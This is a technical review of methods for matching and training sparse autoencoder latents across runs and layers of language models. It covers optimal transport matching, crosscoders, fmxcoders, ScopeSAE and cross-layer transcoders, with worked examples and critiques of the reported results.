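Decoder similarity and activation similarity can agree well in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found a high correlation between the two measures over the range that mattered for its experiments. However, 657 latents in the larger SAE had low decoder similarity to every latent in the smaller one, so comparing decoder directions gives no good candidate to check for those latents.

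### How effects depend on activations and directions

If removing a latent changes the activation only slightly, its effect on the logits is approximately $e_j \approx -z_j J d_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. Suppose $J$ is also the same on every token. The averages then separate into a part that depends on the activations and a part that depends on the directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k] \approx \mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]\,(J d_j \cdot J d_k), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert e_j \rVert^2 \approx \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\lVert J d_j \rVert^2.$$

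Substituting these into the definition gives

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx s_{\text{act}}(j,k) \cos(J d_j, J d_k).$$

Two latents with an activation similarity of 0.9, whose transformed directions have a cosine of 0.5, would have a causal similarity of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). Since a cosine is at most 1, causal similarity cannot be higher than activation similarity. Two latents therefore need a high activation similarity to match closely in their effects, but that alone is not enough.

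The cosine between the original decoder directions does not appear in the result, and $J$ can change that cosine completely. For example, suppose one SAE represents the logit gap along $a_2$ and another represents it along $a_3$, which the later layers weight ten times as strongly, as in the earlier end-to-end example. The two latents are active on the same tokens and have the same effect, so their activation similarity and causal similarity are both 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

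Nearly identical directions can also have opposite effects. Let $u$ and $v$ now be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose

$$d_j = \frac{u + 0.1v}{\sqrt{1.01}}, \qquad d_k = \frac{u - 0.1v}{\sqrt{1.01}}.$$

Suppose two latents have decoder directions $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their decoder similarity is $0.99/1.01 \approx 0.98$. If later layers ignore $u$, only the $v$ components matter, and these point in opposite directions. Trained SAEs may contain milder versions of this. For example, Braun and colleagues found 593 local latents in GPT-2 small whose directions share a component that hardly affects the output, which makes the latents look more alike than their effects are.

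Matching by decoder weights alone therefore uses neither of the two factors that determine causal similarity. No cut-off on decoder similarity can guarantee that two latents do the same thing, and a low value doesn't rule it out. The finding that purely end-to-end SAEs learn different latents from different seeds relied on decoder directions, so some of those latents might have the same effects despite their different directions. Measuring causal similarity would show how many do.

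The formula depends on strong assumptions. In a real transformer, $J$ varies with the text because of attention, normalisation and the nonlinear MLPs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that steering along the same direction can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. For a varying $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues give a different upper limit, which weights each token by how strongly the output responds to the two directions. Latents that are rarely active together could still have similar effects if the output is especially sensitive on the tokens where both are active.

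The effects also have to be small. Suppose $G(a) = a + 9a^3$, the activation is 0, and removing a latent lowers it to −1. The derivative at 0 is 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in $G$ is −1, but the actual change is −10. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error, but using it requires limits on the curvature of the model's output along the whole path from the original activation to the changed one.

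### What changes across layers

The framework covers two SAEs at the same location, such as SAEs from two training runs at one layer. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, and a single $J$ applies to both.

Activation similarity is the easiest to apply across layers, because it only needs the latents' activations on the same tokens. But it would miss a feature that attention copies from one token to another. Decoder similarity also assumes that directions keep their meaning between layers.

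Each layer has its own Jacobian for computing effects. If both Jacobians are constant, the same algebra gives an effect similarity of $s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cos(J_A d_j, J_B d_k)$. This is harder to interpret than similarity within a single layer. Removing a latent at layer 5 can also switch off a layer 6 latent that depends on it, so two latents may have similar effects because one helps cause the other.

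### Dividing one latent among several

A one-to-one match can't represent feature splitting, whichever similarity measure a researcher chooses. Optimal transport can, because it gives each latent a quantity that it may divide among several latents in the other dictionary. It chooses the division that minimizes total dissimilarity, weighting each pair of latents by the quantity moved between them.

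Suvorikova and colleagues use a latent's energy, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$, as the quantity, and divide it by the total for its SAE. Let $p_j$ and $q_k$ be the resulting shares in the two dictionaries. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$ whose rows add up to the $p_j$ and whose columns add up to the $q_k$. The method chooses the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p \otimes q), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\big(1 - s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big).$$

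The plan $p \otimes q$ has entries $p_j q_k$, so it divides each latent among all the latents in the other dictionary in proportion to their energies. The penalty pulls the solution towards this plan, which makes it unique and easier to compute but also spreads each latent over more matches. The sum $\sum c_{jk} P_{jk}$ measures the discrepancy between the dictionaries. With equal shares, equal numbers of latents and no penalty, the problem reduces to the one-to-one assignment that SAE Match solves, except that it compares activations instead of weights.

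Suppose one SAE has a single latent with activation $z$, and another SAE splits it into two that are never active together. They keep the same decoder direction and the same strengths. The larger one holds 75 per cent of the energy and the smaller one 25 per cent. For the larger one,

$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{0.75\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2] \times 0.75\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87.$$

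The same calculation for the smaller one gives $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.50$.

| Latent after the split | Share of energy | Activation similarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 75% | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Smaller | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If these are the only latents, the plan has to assign 75 per cent of the original latent to the larger one and 25 per cent to the smaller one, which recovers the split exactly. A one-to-one match would match only the larger latent. A similarity cut-off would also fail, because the similarity is the square root of a latent's share of the original energy. A cut-off of 0.7 excludes every latent with less than 49 per cent of that energy, so it would find no match after an even split into three.

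The discrepancy in the example is $0.75 \times 0.27 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.45$, even though the two latents together reproduce the original perfectly. The discrepancy therefore includes both differences in how two dictionaries divide the same information and information that only one of them has.

In a simple model of absorption, the plan also recovers how much of a general latent's energy a specific latent has absorbed. If the "short" latent absorbed 10 per cent of the energy of "starts with S", the plan would assign it 10 per cent. This result holds only when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, no other latents are available, and similarity is measured by comparing activations. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which causal similarity leads to a different plan, because the general and specific latents have opposite effects on the output.

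### Differences between training runs

Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds, with five seeds in each setting. The smallest setting used the TinyStories-1M model and SAEs with 64 latents, 16 of them active on each token. They compared these SAEs on 768 passages about animals and 768 about family.

With $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average discrepancy was 1.028 on text about animals and 1.054 on text about family. Much of that comes from the penalty, since comparing an SAE with itself gave about 0.38. Without the penalty, the averages were 0.69 and 0.71, equivalent to an average activation similarity of about 0.65. The discrepancy was slightly higher on text about family in all ten pairs, and in all 190 pairs when the test used 20 seeds.

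In the same SAEs, the number of matches depended heavily on the similarity measure. Only 1.1 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another run with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. For activation similarity, the figure was 29 per cent on family and 31 per cent on animals. The cut-offs are not equivalent, because each latent is active on a quarter of tokens on average, so unrelated latents often overlap. Still, a researcher using decoder directions would conclude that the runs shared almost no features.

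A match can also be lopsided. On the family passages, one latent that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my" had 98.75 per cent of its energy assigned to a similar latent in another run, but that amount made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's energy. The second latent covers nearly everything the first does and a good deal more.

The overall difference between topics did not replicate in larger models. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The gap between the topics ranged from −2.3 to +2.1 per cent, and in tests with ten seeds it was not statistically significant for any of the three models. But which latents matched still depended on the text. In each setting, 55 to 73 of 120 tested fractions differed significantly between the topics. Two dictionaries can therefore agree equally well on two kinds of text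 even though different latents match on each.

Rare text is a particular problem for such estimates. In a simulation where one document in 200 was of an unusual type with a large influence on the result, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values 27.5 per cent of the time with 64 documents and 93.5 per cent of the time with 4,096. A small sample often contains no examples of the unusual type, and nothing in the sample shows that they are missing.

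To see where the discrepancy came from, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by energy on separate text. In the six settings with larger SAEs, the highest-energy latents, which together held about half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the discrepancy. Each SAE had at most 16 of these latents, which often responded to punctuation and common function words. The lowest-energy group held about 10 per cent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the discrepancy.

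This suggests that separate runs agree least on weak or rare latents, although the penalty may explain part of the result. Matching a latent entirely to a partner with the same energy share $m$ adds $\varepsilon \ln(1/m)$ to the objective per unit of energy. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the value used here, this is 0.23 for a latent with a tenth of the energy and 0.92 for one with a ten-thousandth, so the blurring affects weak latents most. The blurring was severe in Pythia, where the plan matched only 28 to 29 per cent of the energy to the same latent when an SAE was compared with itself. Comparing the energy groups in these self-comparisons would show how much of the discrepancy the penalty creates.

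### Comparing latents through hidden states

Cao and colleagues also use optimal transport, but to measure the distance between one pair of latents at different layers. They argue that decoder directions from different layers are hard to compare because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different set of activations. Their method instead compares the contexts in which the latents are active:

1. For each latent, find the 500 tokens on which it is most active, and weight each token by its activation.
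2. Look up the model's hidden states for those tokens at the target layer, whichever layer the latent came from. Every latent is now a weighted set of points in the same space.
3. Find the 25 candidates whose average points are closest to that of the target latent.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance to each candidate, which is the lowest cost of moving one set of weighted points onto the other, and choose the closest.

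The latents don't have to be active on the same tokens. If one responds to "panic" in one article and the other responds to it in a different article, their activation similarity on those articles is 0, but the hidden states may be close.

Comparing the whole sets of points can also reveal differences that are lost when comparing only their averages. In one dimension, suppose half of one latent's weight is at 0 and half is at 10, while all of another's is at 5. The two latents have the same average, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 5.

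Cao and colleagues compared their method with SAE Match, nearest-neighbour matching and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much an earlier latent contributes to a later one. The table extends the comparison in the previous section and again gives the percentage of matched pairs that a language model judged similar from their descriptions. It shows only the best result for the weight-based methods.

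| Model and layers | Hidden states | Best weight-based result | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

The gains in GPT-2 are too small to be reliable when measured on 100 latents. The published error ranges come from repeating the judgements on the same latents, so they don't show how much the gains would vary with a different sample. The gains in Gemma 2, whose SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs, are large.

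However, the comparison is biased towards the new method, because the judge's descriptions come from the text on which each latent is most active, and the method uses much the same information to choose its matches. Cao and colleagues also ran a test without this bias, replacing latents with their matches and measuring the model's loss. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2, the loss was 2.7478 with the new method's matches and 2.7477 with nearest-neighbour matches, so this test is no evidence that the better descriptions correspond to more similar functions.

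Most of the benefit seems to come from looking up the hidden states rather than from the transport distance. Comparing only the average points did slightly worse between neighbouring layers (66.4 per cent in GPT-2 and 55.2 per cent in Gemma 2) but better between distant layers (19.6 per cent between layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2, and 39.6 per cent between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2).

Another test used latents at a single layer, so changes between layers could not explain the result. Cao and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on all 100 sums of two digits and recorded which sums activated each latent. A latent for "the first number is 5", for example, would be active on ten of them. Ten volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced each match, rated the matches for 100 latents and clearly preferred those based on hidden states. This is better evidence than the text descriptions because the volunteers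 could see which sums each latent responded to.

### Grouping the latents in a circuit

The same distance can simplify a feature circuit, which is a graph of the latents that influence a prediction and the links between them. Such a graph can have hundreds of latents, so researchers often group similar ones by hand. Cao and colleagues automated this by joining each token's hidden states from all layers into one vector, computing the distance between every pair of latents, and clustering the latents by those distances.

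For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they reduced 50 latents to seven groups, which resembled a published grouping made by hand. They also ran a test on 200 circuits, in which a language model used half of a sample of a group's latents to describe the group, then tried to distinguish the other half from an equal number of latents from outside the group. Guessing would score about 0.5.

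With 50 latents per circuit, the method scored 0.605 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.582 for groups chosen by a language model and 0.549 for SAE Match. On GPT-2 it scored 0.688, about the same as nearest-neighbour similarity at 0.690. With 200 latents per circuit, it scored highest on both models, but by only about 0.02. The groups are therefore somewhat easier to recognise, though the Gemma scores are not far above chance.

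### Causal links between dissimilar latents

Droste and colleagues test whether decoder similarity can identify the latents that cause a later one to activate. They look for a state latent $s$ in the residual stream and an update latent $u$ in the next layer's MLP output that together predict a target latent $t$ in the stream after that layer. Each combination gets the score

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)},$$

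where $\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation when both other latents are active. Suppose it averages 0.1 on all tokens, 0.2 when $s$ is active, 0.3 when $u$ is active and 1.4 when both are, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is then $(1.4 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.1)/0.5 = 2$. A high score means that the combination predicts more than the two latents would separately.

To test a prediction, Droste and colleagues removed the update latent's contribution from the MLP output wherever both $s$ and $u$ were active. They counted the effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two standard deviations. The main experiment used 20 million tokens to find combinations in Pythia-160M, with SAEs of 33,024 latents. In a preliminary check on Gemma 3 4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of 231,198 combinations.

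| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both decoder similarities below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both decoder similarities below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two decoder similarities compare the target with the state latent and with the update latent. In Pythia, 70.2 per cent of the 3,211 combinations with a similarity of at least 0.7 between update and target had a strong effect, compared with 14.5 per cent of all combinations. But they included only about 6 per cent of the strong effects. Decoder similarity was more useful in Gemma, where the 30,000 combinations with the highest similarity between update and target included 68.2 per cent of the strong effects that the check had found.

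The threshold for a strong effect may be lenient for rare latents. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, a latent that is active at strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of two standard deviations, 0.64, would then count as strong, though it is only about 6 per cent of the latent's usual strength. The selection may also favour dissimilar latents, because the score is higher for combinations that predict more than either latent does alone. Droste and colleagues note that the search was not exhaustive, so the 88 per cent figure applies only to the combinations they found, not to every causal link between the layers.

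It is also not an error rate for matching. A latent for a person's name and another for a sports context might together activate a latent for basketball. Neither would be the same feature as basketball, so a low decoder similarity would be correct. Nearest-neighbour matching could find the right counterpart for the basketball latent and still miss both of its causes. The result is a more serious problem for flow graphs like those of Laptev and colleagues, which use decoder similarity to infer where a latent came from.

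## Learning features for several layers together

Joint training makes the dictionaries for different layers correspond from the start, whereas matching can only pair the latents that separate training produced. Some methods share latent activations across layers, some share directions, and some train the latents at one layer to predict those at the next.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design in a research note that they described as preliminary. If $a^{(l)}$ is a token's activation at layer $l$, then

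$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} a^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} z + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}.$$

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all layers share one set of latents $z$. Latent $i$ therefore has a single activation and $L$ decoder directions, one per layer, which can all differ. Training minimises the squared error summed over the layers, with a limit or a penalty on active latents. A feature that persists through eight layers takes up one active latent instead of eight.

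In a made-up example, a crosscoder covers two layers with two-dimensional activations, and all biases are zero.

| Latent | Direction at layer 1 | Direction at layer 2 | Norms | Where it is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 and 2 | Both layers |
| B | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | Layer 2 only |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | Layer 1 only |

If A has activation 3, B has activation 1 and C is off, the reconstructions are $(3, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 6)$ at layer 2. A's directions at the two layers are perpendicular, so comparing the decoder weights of separate SAEs would not have matched them. The crosscoder learns them as one feature because the two components rise and fall together.

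The norms are comparable only if the layers have activations of similar size. If activations at layer 2 are generally twice as long as at layer 1, A's larger norm there doesn't mean the feature has become more important. Rescaling each layer's activations before training removes this problem.

A latent whose norm is near zero at every layer but one may not be a feature of that layer alone. Crosscoders can also compare two models, or snapshots of one model during training, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). When comparing two models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. The equations are the same when layers replace models, so single-layer latents call for similar caution, though this is only an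 analogy.

The crosscoder above is acausal, because its latents read later layers and then help to reconstruct earlier ones. Suppose a model works out at layer 2 whether "bank" means a river bank. An acausal latent can read the answer at layer 2 and be active in the description of layer 1, where the model did not yet have it. In a causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones:

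$$z^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} a^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat a^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(l' \to l)} z^{(l')} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}.$$

A stricter version, the causal crosscoder, writes only to later layers. It is better suited to tracing a computation, but it needs a decoder for every pair of layers and may need several latents for a feature that the model builds up gradually.

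### What a shared activation leaves open

A crosscoder latent has the same activation at every layer by construction, so this is not evidence that it plays the same role at each layer. Suppose layer 1 has a direction for the word "panic", layer 2 adds a direction for negative emotion, and the two almost always occur together in the training text. Training favours merging them into one latent with both directions, for the same reason that it causes absorption. The merged features might be a cause and its effect, two effects of an earlier cause, or two properties that happen to coincide.

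An intervention can help tell these apart. In the two-layer example, a researcher could subtract A's contribution, $(3, 0)$, from the activation at layer 1 and let the model compute layer 2. If the model carries A forward, the activation at layer 2 should lose roughly $(0, 6)$. If the activation stays at $(1, 6)$, layer 2 gets that component from somewhere else. A loss would show only that the two components are connected, since attention at one layer and the MLP at the next could still use the feature for different purposes.

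### Which layers a crosscoder latent reads

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether crosscoder latents combine information from several layers at all. They set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and measure the average relative change $S_i^{(l)}$ in latent $i$'s activation. The latent's functional coherence is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{(l)}}{\max_l S_i^{(l)}}.$$

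It ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to $L$, when all layers matter equally. With two layers, changes of 90 and 10 per cent give 1.11, and changes of 50 per cent each give 2. Replacing $S_i^{(l)}$ with the decoder norms gives a second measure, norm coherence.

Standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. So a typical latent writes to all eight layers but depends mainly on one or two.

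Demou and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. But the residual stream carries features forward, so a crosscoder could read a persistent feature at the layer where it is clearest and still write it to all eight layers. Both measures would then be correct, because one measures where the latent gets its information and the other measures where it contributes to the reconstruction. The examples give some support to Demou and colleagues' interpretation. In Gemma 2 2B, the latents with the lowest functional coherence responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words, while those with the highest responded to US states and cities or to verbs of advocacy.

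The fmxcoder changes the crosscoder in two ways. First, it builds the weights for all layers from shared factors. The encoder weight for dimension $j$, latent $i$ and layer $l$ is

$$E_{j,i,l} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_l\big),$$

where each $G$ is a small matrix and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form with its own factors. An update to $G^{(2)}_i$ changes latent $i$'s weights at every layer, and an update to $G^{(3)}_l$ changes layer $l$ for every latent.

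The second change is stochastic layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by zeros, independently for each token, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens ($1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$) have at least one layer missing, so a latent that depends on a single layer sometimes fails when the reconstruction needs it.

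The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on six classification tasks such as identifying a text's language or a news story's topic. Each score uses the single latent that best separates the classes.

| Model | Local SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
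| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder also reconstructed activations much better than the crosscoder did. In Gemma, it explained 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 78 per cent for the crosscoder and 87 per cent for local SAEs.

However, the highest F1 scores and the increase in coherence came from different settings. Only masking raised functional coherence, from about 2 to about 4 in Pythia-410M, but it lowered the F1 scores. The best classifiers therefore depended on about as few layers as ordinary crosscoder latents, so their advantage can't come from reading more layers.

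The factorisation seems to restrict an individual latent very little, despite the term "low-rank". In Pythia-410M, each latent has its own $302 \times 27$ matrix with 8,154 entries, almost as many as the 8,192 encoder weights it would have in a standard crosscoder. The benefit may come mostly from shared factors spreading each update across layers and latents.

Higher functional coherence is weak evidence of success, because masking trains the fmxcoder on the same change that the measure applies. The semantic labels are more independent evidence. In Gemma, GPT-4o mini classed 3,319 of 16,384 latents as semantic concepts with masking, compared with 405 for the crosscoder, and it classed fewer as surface patterns. In the other three models, both counts rose. Each result comes from one training run, and Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o mini is not always reliable at telling the two categories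 apart.

### One dictionary for every layer

A multi-layer SAE applies the same encoder and decoder to each layer separately. Each latent has the same direction at every layer but can be active at different strengths, unlike a crosscoder latent, which has a single activation shared across layers and a different direction at each one. This makes it easy to follow a multi-layer SAE latent through the model if the feature keeps its direction.

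Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained such SAEs in 2024 and found that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer. That layer could differ between tokens, a finding that Zeng and colleagues cite in support of their own design. A latent can therefore be active at many layers across a body of text without staying active through them on any one token. This is possibly because a feature's direction drifts, so that a slightly different latent represents it at the next layer. A shared dictionary would then contain several latents for one feature.

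RouteSAE, from 2025, trains one dictionary but uses only one layer's activation for each token. A small trained router network gives each layer a weight $p_l$, and the SAE reconstructs the activation from the layer with the largest weight. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the router could select from layers 3 to 11 but selected layer 3 for 99.4 per cent of tokens, so the SAE was in effect trained on a single layer. They attribute the router's selection to the loss, $\lVert p_l a^{(l)} - \hat a \rVert_2^2$, which favours the layer that is easiest to reconstruct.

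ScopeSAE replaces the router with the gradient-based choice described earlier. For each token, it selects the layer with the largest

$$s_l = \nabla_{a^{(l)}} \ln p \cdot a^{(l)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token. This is a first-order estimate of how much $\ln p$ would fall if the activation at layer $l$ were zero. (Zeng and colleagues also standardise the scores across layers for each token, but this can't change which score is largest.) The choices were far more even than the router's, with 15.4 per cent at layer 3, 17.8 per cent at layer 11, and 8 to 10 per cent at each layer in between.

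| Measure, with 64 active latents | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | Crosscoder | TopK SAE, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o interpretability score, 1 to 5 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.15 |
| Latents active at least once | 99.8% | 99.7% | 8.8% | 97.0% |
| Cross-entropy loss change | −0.20 | +0.11 | – | +0.10 |
| KL divergence from the model's output | 495 | 83 | – | 109 |

ScopeSAE also had 5,319 latents that counted as interpretable, compared with 2,784 for RouteSAE. A latent counted if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts, so the count depends on the scale of the activations as well as their meaning.

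Zeng and colleagues also tried using the model's own most likely token, instead of the actual next token, to choose the layer. The loss still fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 when they used the actual token, so access to the right answer doesn't explain the improvement.

ScopeSAE's KL divergence from the original model was much higher than that of RouteSAE or the TopK SAE, which remains a problem for anyone who wants to explain that model. (The KL values in the table seem to be totals over whole passages, not averages per token.) Zeng and colleagues reasonably say that a high divergence is expected when the reconstruction improves the predictions, but better predictions don't make the reconstruction a more faithful description of the model. After they fine-tuned the decoder to reproduce the model's output, the KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 and the loss was 0.07 higher than the model's.

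In steering tests, GPT-4o rated the steered response better 62.5 per cent of the time when ScopeSAE amplified latents associated with helpful answers, compared with 46.0 per cent for RouteSAE. ScopeSAE was the only method whose effects went in the expected direction for both helpful and harmful latents, whether they were amplified or suppressed. Each latent was tested on only 50 prompts in each direction, so the result for a single latent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

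ScopeSAE uses one dictionary for nine layers, but 87 of 100 sampled latents drew all their activations from a single layer each. This is the most relevant result for following features across layers.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP instead of only describing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used for circuit tracing in 2025, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{(l)}$ is the MLP's input at layer $l$ and $y^{(l)}$ its output, then

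$$z^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(l' \to l)} z^{(l')}.$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) resembles a causal crosscoder whose targets are MLP outputs. A CLT latent therefore represents a contribution to the computation rather than information that merely persists in the residual stream.

Allowing latents to write to later layers shortens the circuits. If five MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders may need a latent at each of them, while a CLT can use one. But the shorter circuit can leave out real steps. Suppose MLP 1 writes a direction $u$, and MLP 2 detects $u$ and writes $v$. A single CLT latent at layer 1 could write $u$ to the first output and $v$ to the second. This reconstruction is exact and uses fewer latents, but it does not show that $v$ depends on $u$. If a researcher removed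 $u$ between the two layers, the model would stop writing $v$, but the CLT latent at layer 1 would still predict it.

CLTs are also large. A CLT for a model with 36 layers needs $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ decoder matrices. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a CLT with 32,768 latents at each layer has about 89 billion decoder weights, more than ten times as many as the model has in total.

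Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs of this size and compared ways of limiting the active latents. Their method gives each latent a score,

$$s_i^{(l)} = \max\big(0, u_i^{(l)}\big)\, \big\lVert \big[d_i^{(l \to l)}; \dots; d_i^{(l \to L)}\big] \big\rVert_2,$$

where $u_i^{(l)}$ is the latent's value before selection and the norm covers everything it writes to later layers. For each token, the method keeps the 360 latents with the highest scores in the whole model. Ordinary TopK would instead keep ten at each of the 36 layers. BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a batch during training and then uses fixed thresholds.

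| Selection method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | – |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Using TopK within each layer accounts for 4.5 of the 5.1 percentage points of improvement over JumpReLU, and pooling the layers accounts for the other 0.6. JumpReLU also missed its target of 360 active latents, because its sparsity penalty becomes very weak near the target. BatchTopK left only 26.98 per cent of the variance unexplained during training, but its thresholds were too high for new text and switched off too many latents.

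With ten latents at every layer, the unexplained variance was over 40 per cent at layers 15 to 19 and under 4 per cent at the last layer. With pooling, most of layers 10 to 22 had between 12 and 14 latents, and the last layer had an average of 0.9. Reconstruction improved at 27 layers but worsened by up to 2.2 percentage points at the final nine. The last layers need few latents of their own partly because latents from earlier layers also reconstruct the last layers' outputs, but this reuse may allow the kind of shortcut that left out the step from $u$ to $v$.

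Pooling weakens the CLT's causal structure in another way, because a latent's activation no longer depends only on its own layer's input. For example, if two layers share a budget of two active latents, and the scores are 3 and 2 at layer 1 and 5 and 1 at layer 2, the method keeps the latents that score 5 and 3. If the lower score at layer 2 then rises from 1 to 4, the method keeps the latents that score 5 and 4, and the layer 1 latent switches off although nothing at layer 1 has changed.

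Zhuo and colleagues report that a fixed total makes inactive latents easier to skip during decoding, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. Their circuits were also more complete, meaning that latents accounted for more of the traced influence and reconstruction errors for less. Completeness measures how much a circuit covers, so it wouldn't detect a latent that bypasses one of the model's own steps.

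### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

A CLT latent predicts MLP outputs, and a crosscoder latent reconstructs activations. Neither objective directly rewards latents at one layer for predicting the latents at the next. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin train them to do this, starting at the output and working backwards. Their method, S2S, uses a transcoder at each layer that predicts the whole residual stream after that layer:

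$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} a^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat a^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

Training has two phases:

1. With 64 active latents, train each transcoder to predict the next activation. Train the last one on the KL divergence between the model's output and the output computed from its prediction.
2. Reduce the number of active latents to 32. Train the last transcoder on the KL divergence again, then freeze it.
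3. Move back one layer. Pass the prediction $\hat a^{(t+1)}$ through the next layer's frozen encoder to get predicted latents $\hat z^{(t+1)}$, and minimise
$$\lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2,$$
where $z^{(t+1)}$ comes from the model's actual activation. Freeze this transcoder and repeat step 3 for the layer before it.

The last two steps make up the second phase. An error in $\hat a^{(t+1)}$ now matters only if it changes which of the next layer's latents are active or how strongly. At the last layer, training selects latents for their effect on the output, and each earlier layer learns to predict the layers after it. Unlike end-to-end training, S2S doesn't backpropagate through the language model, so it needs much less compute. But the output affects what earlier layers learn only through this chain of predictions, and a feature that the last layers' latents omit may disappear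 from the chain.

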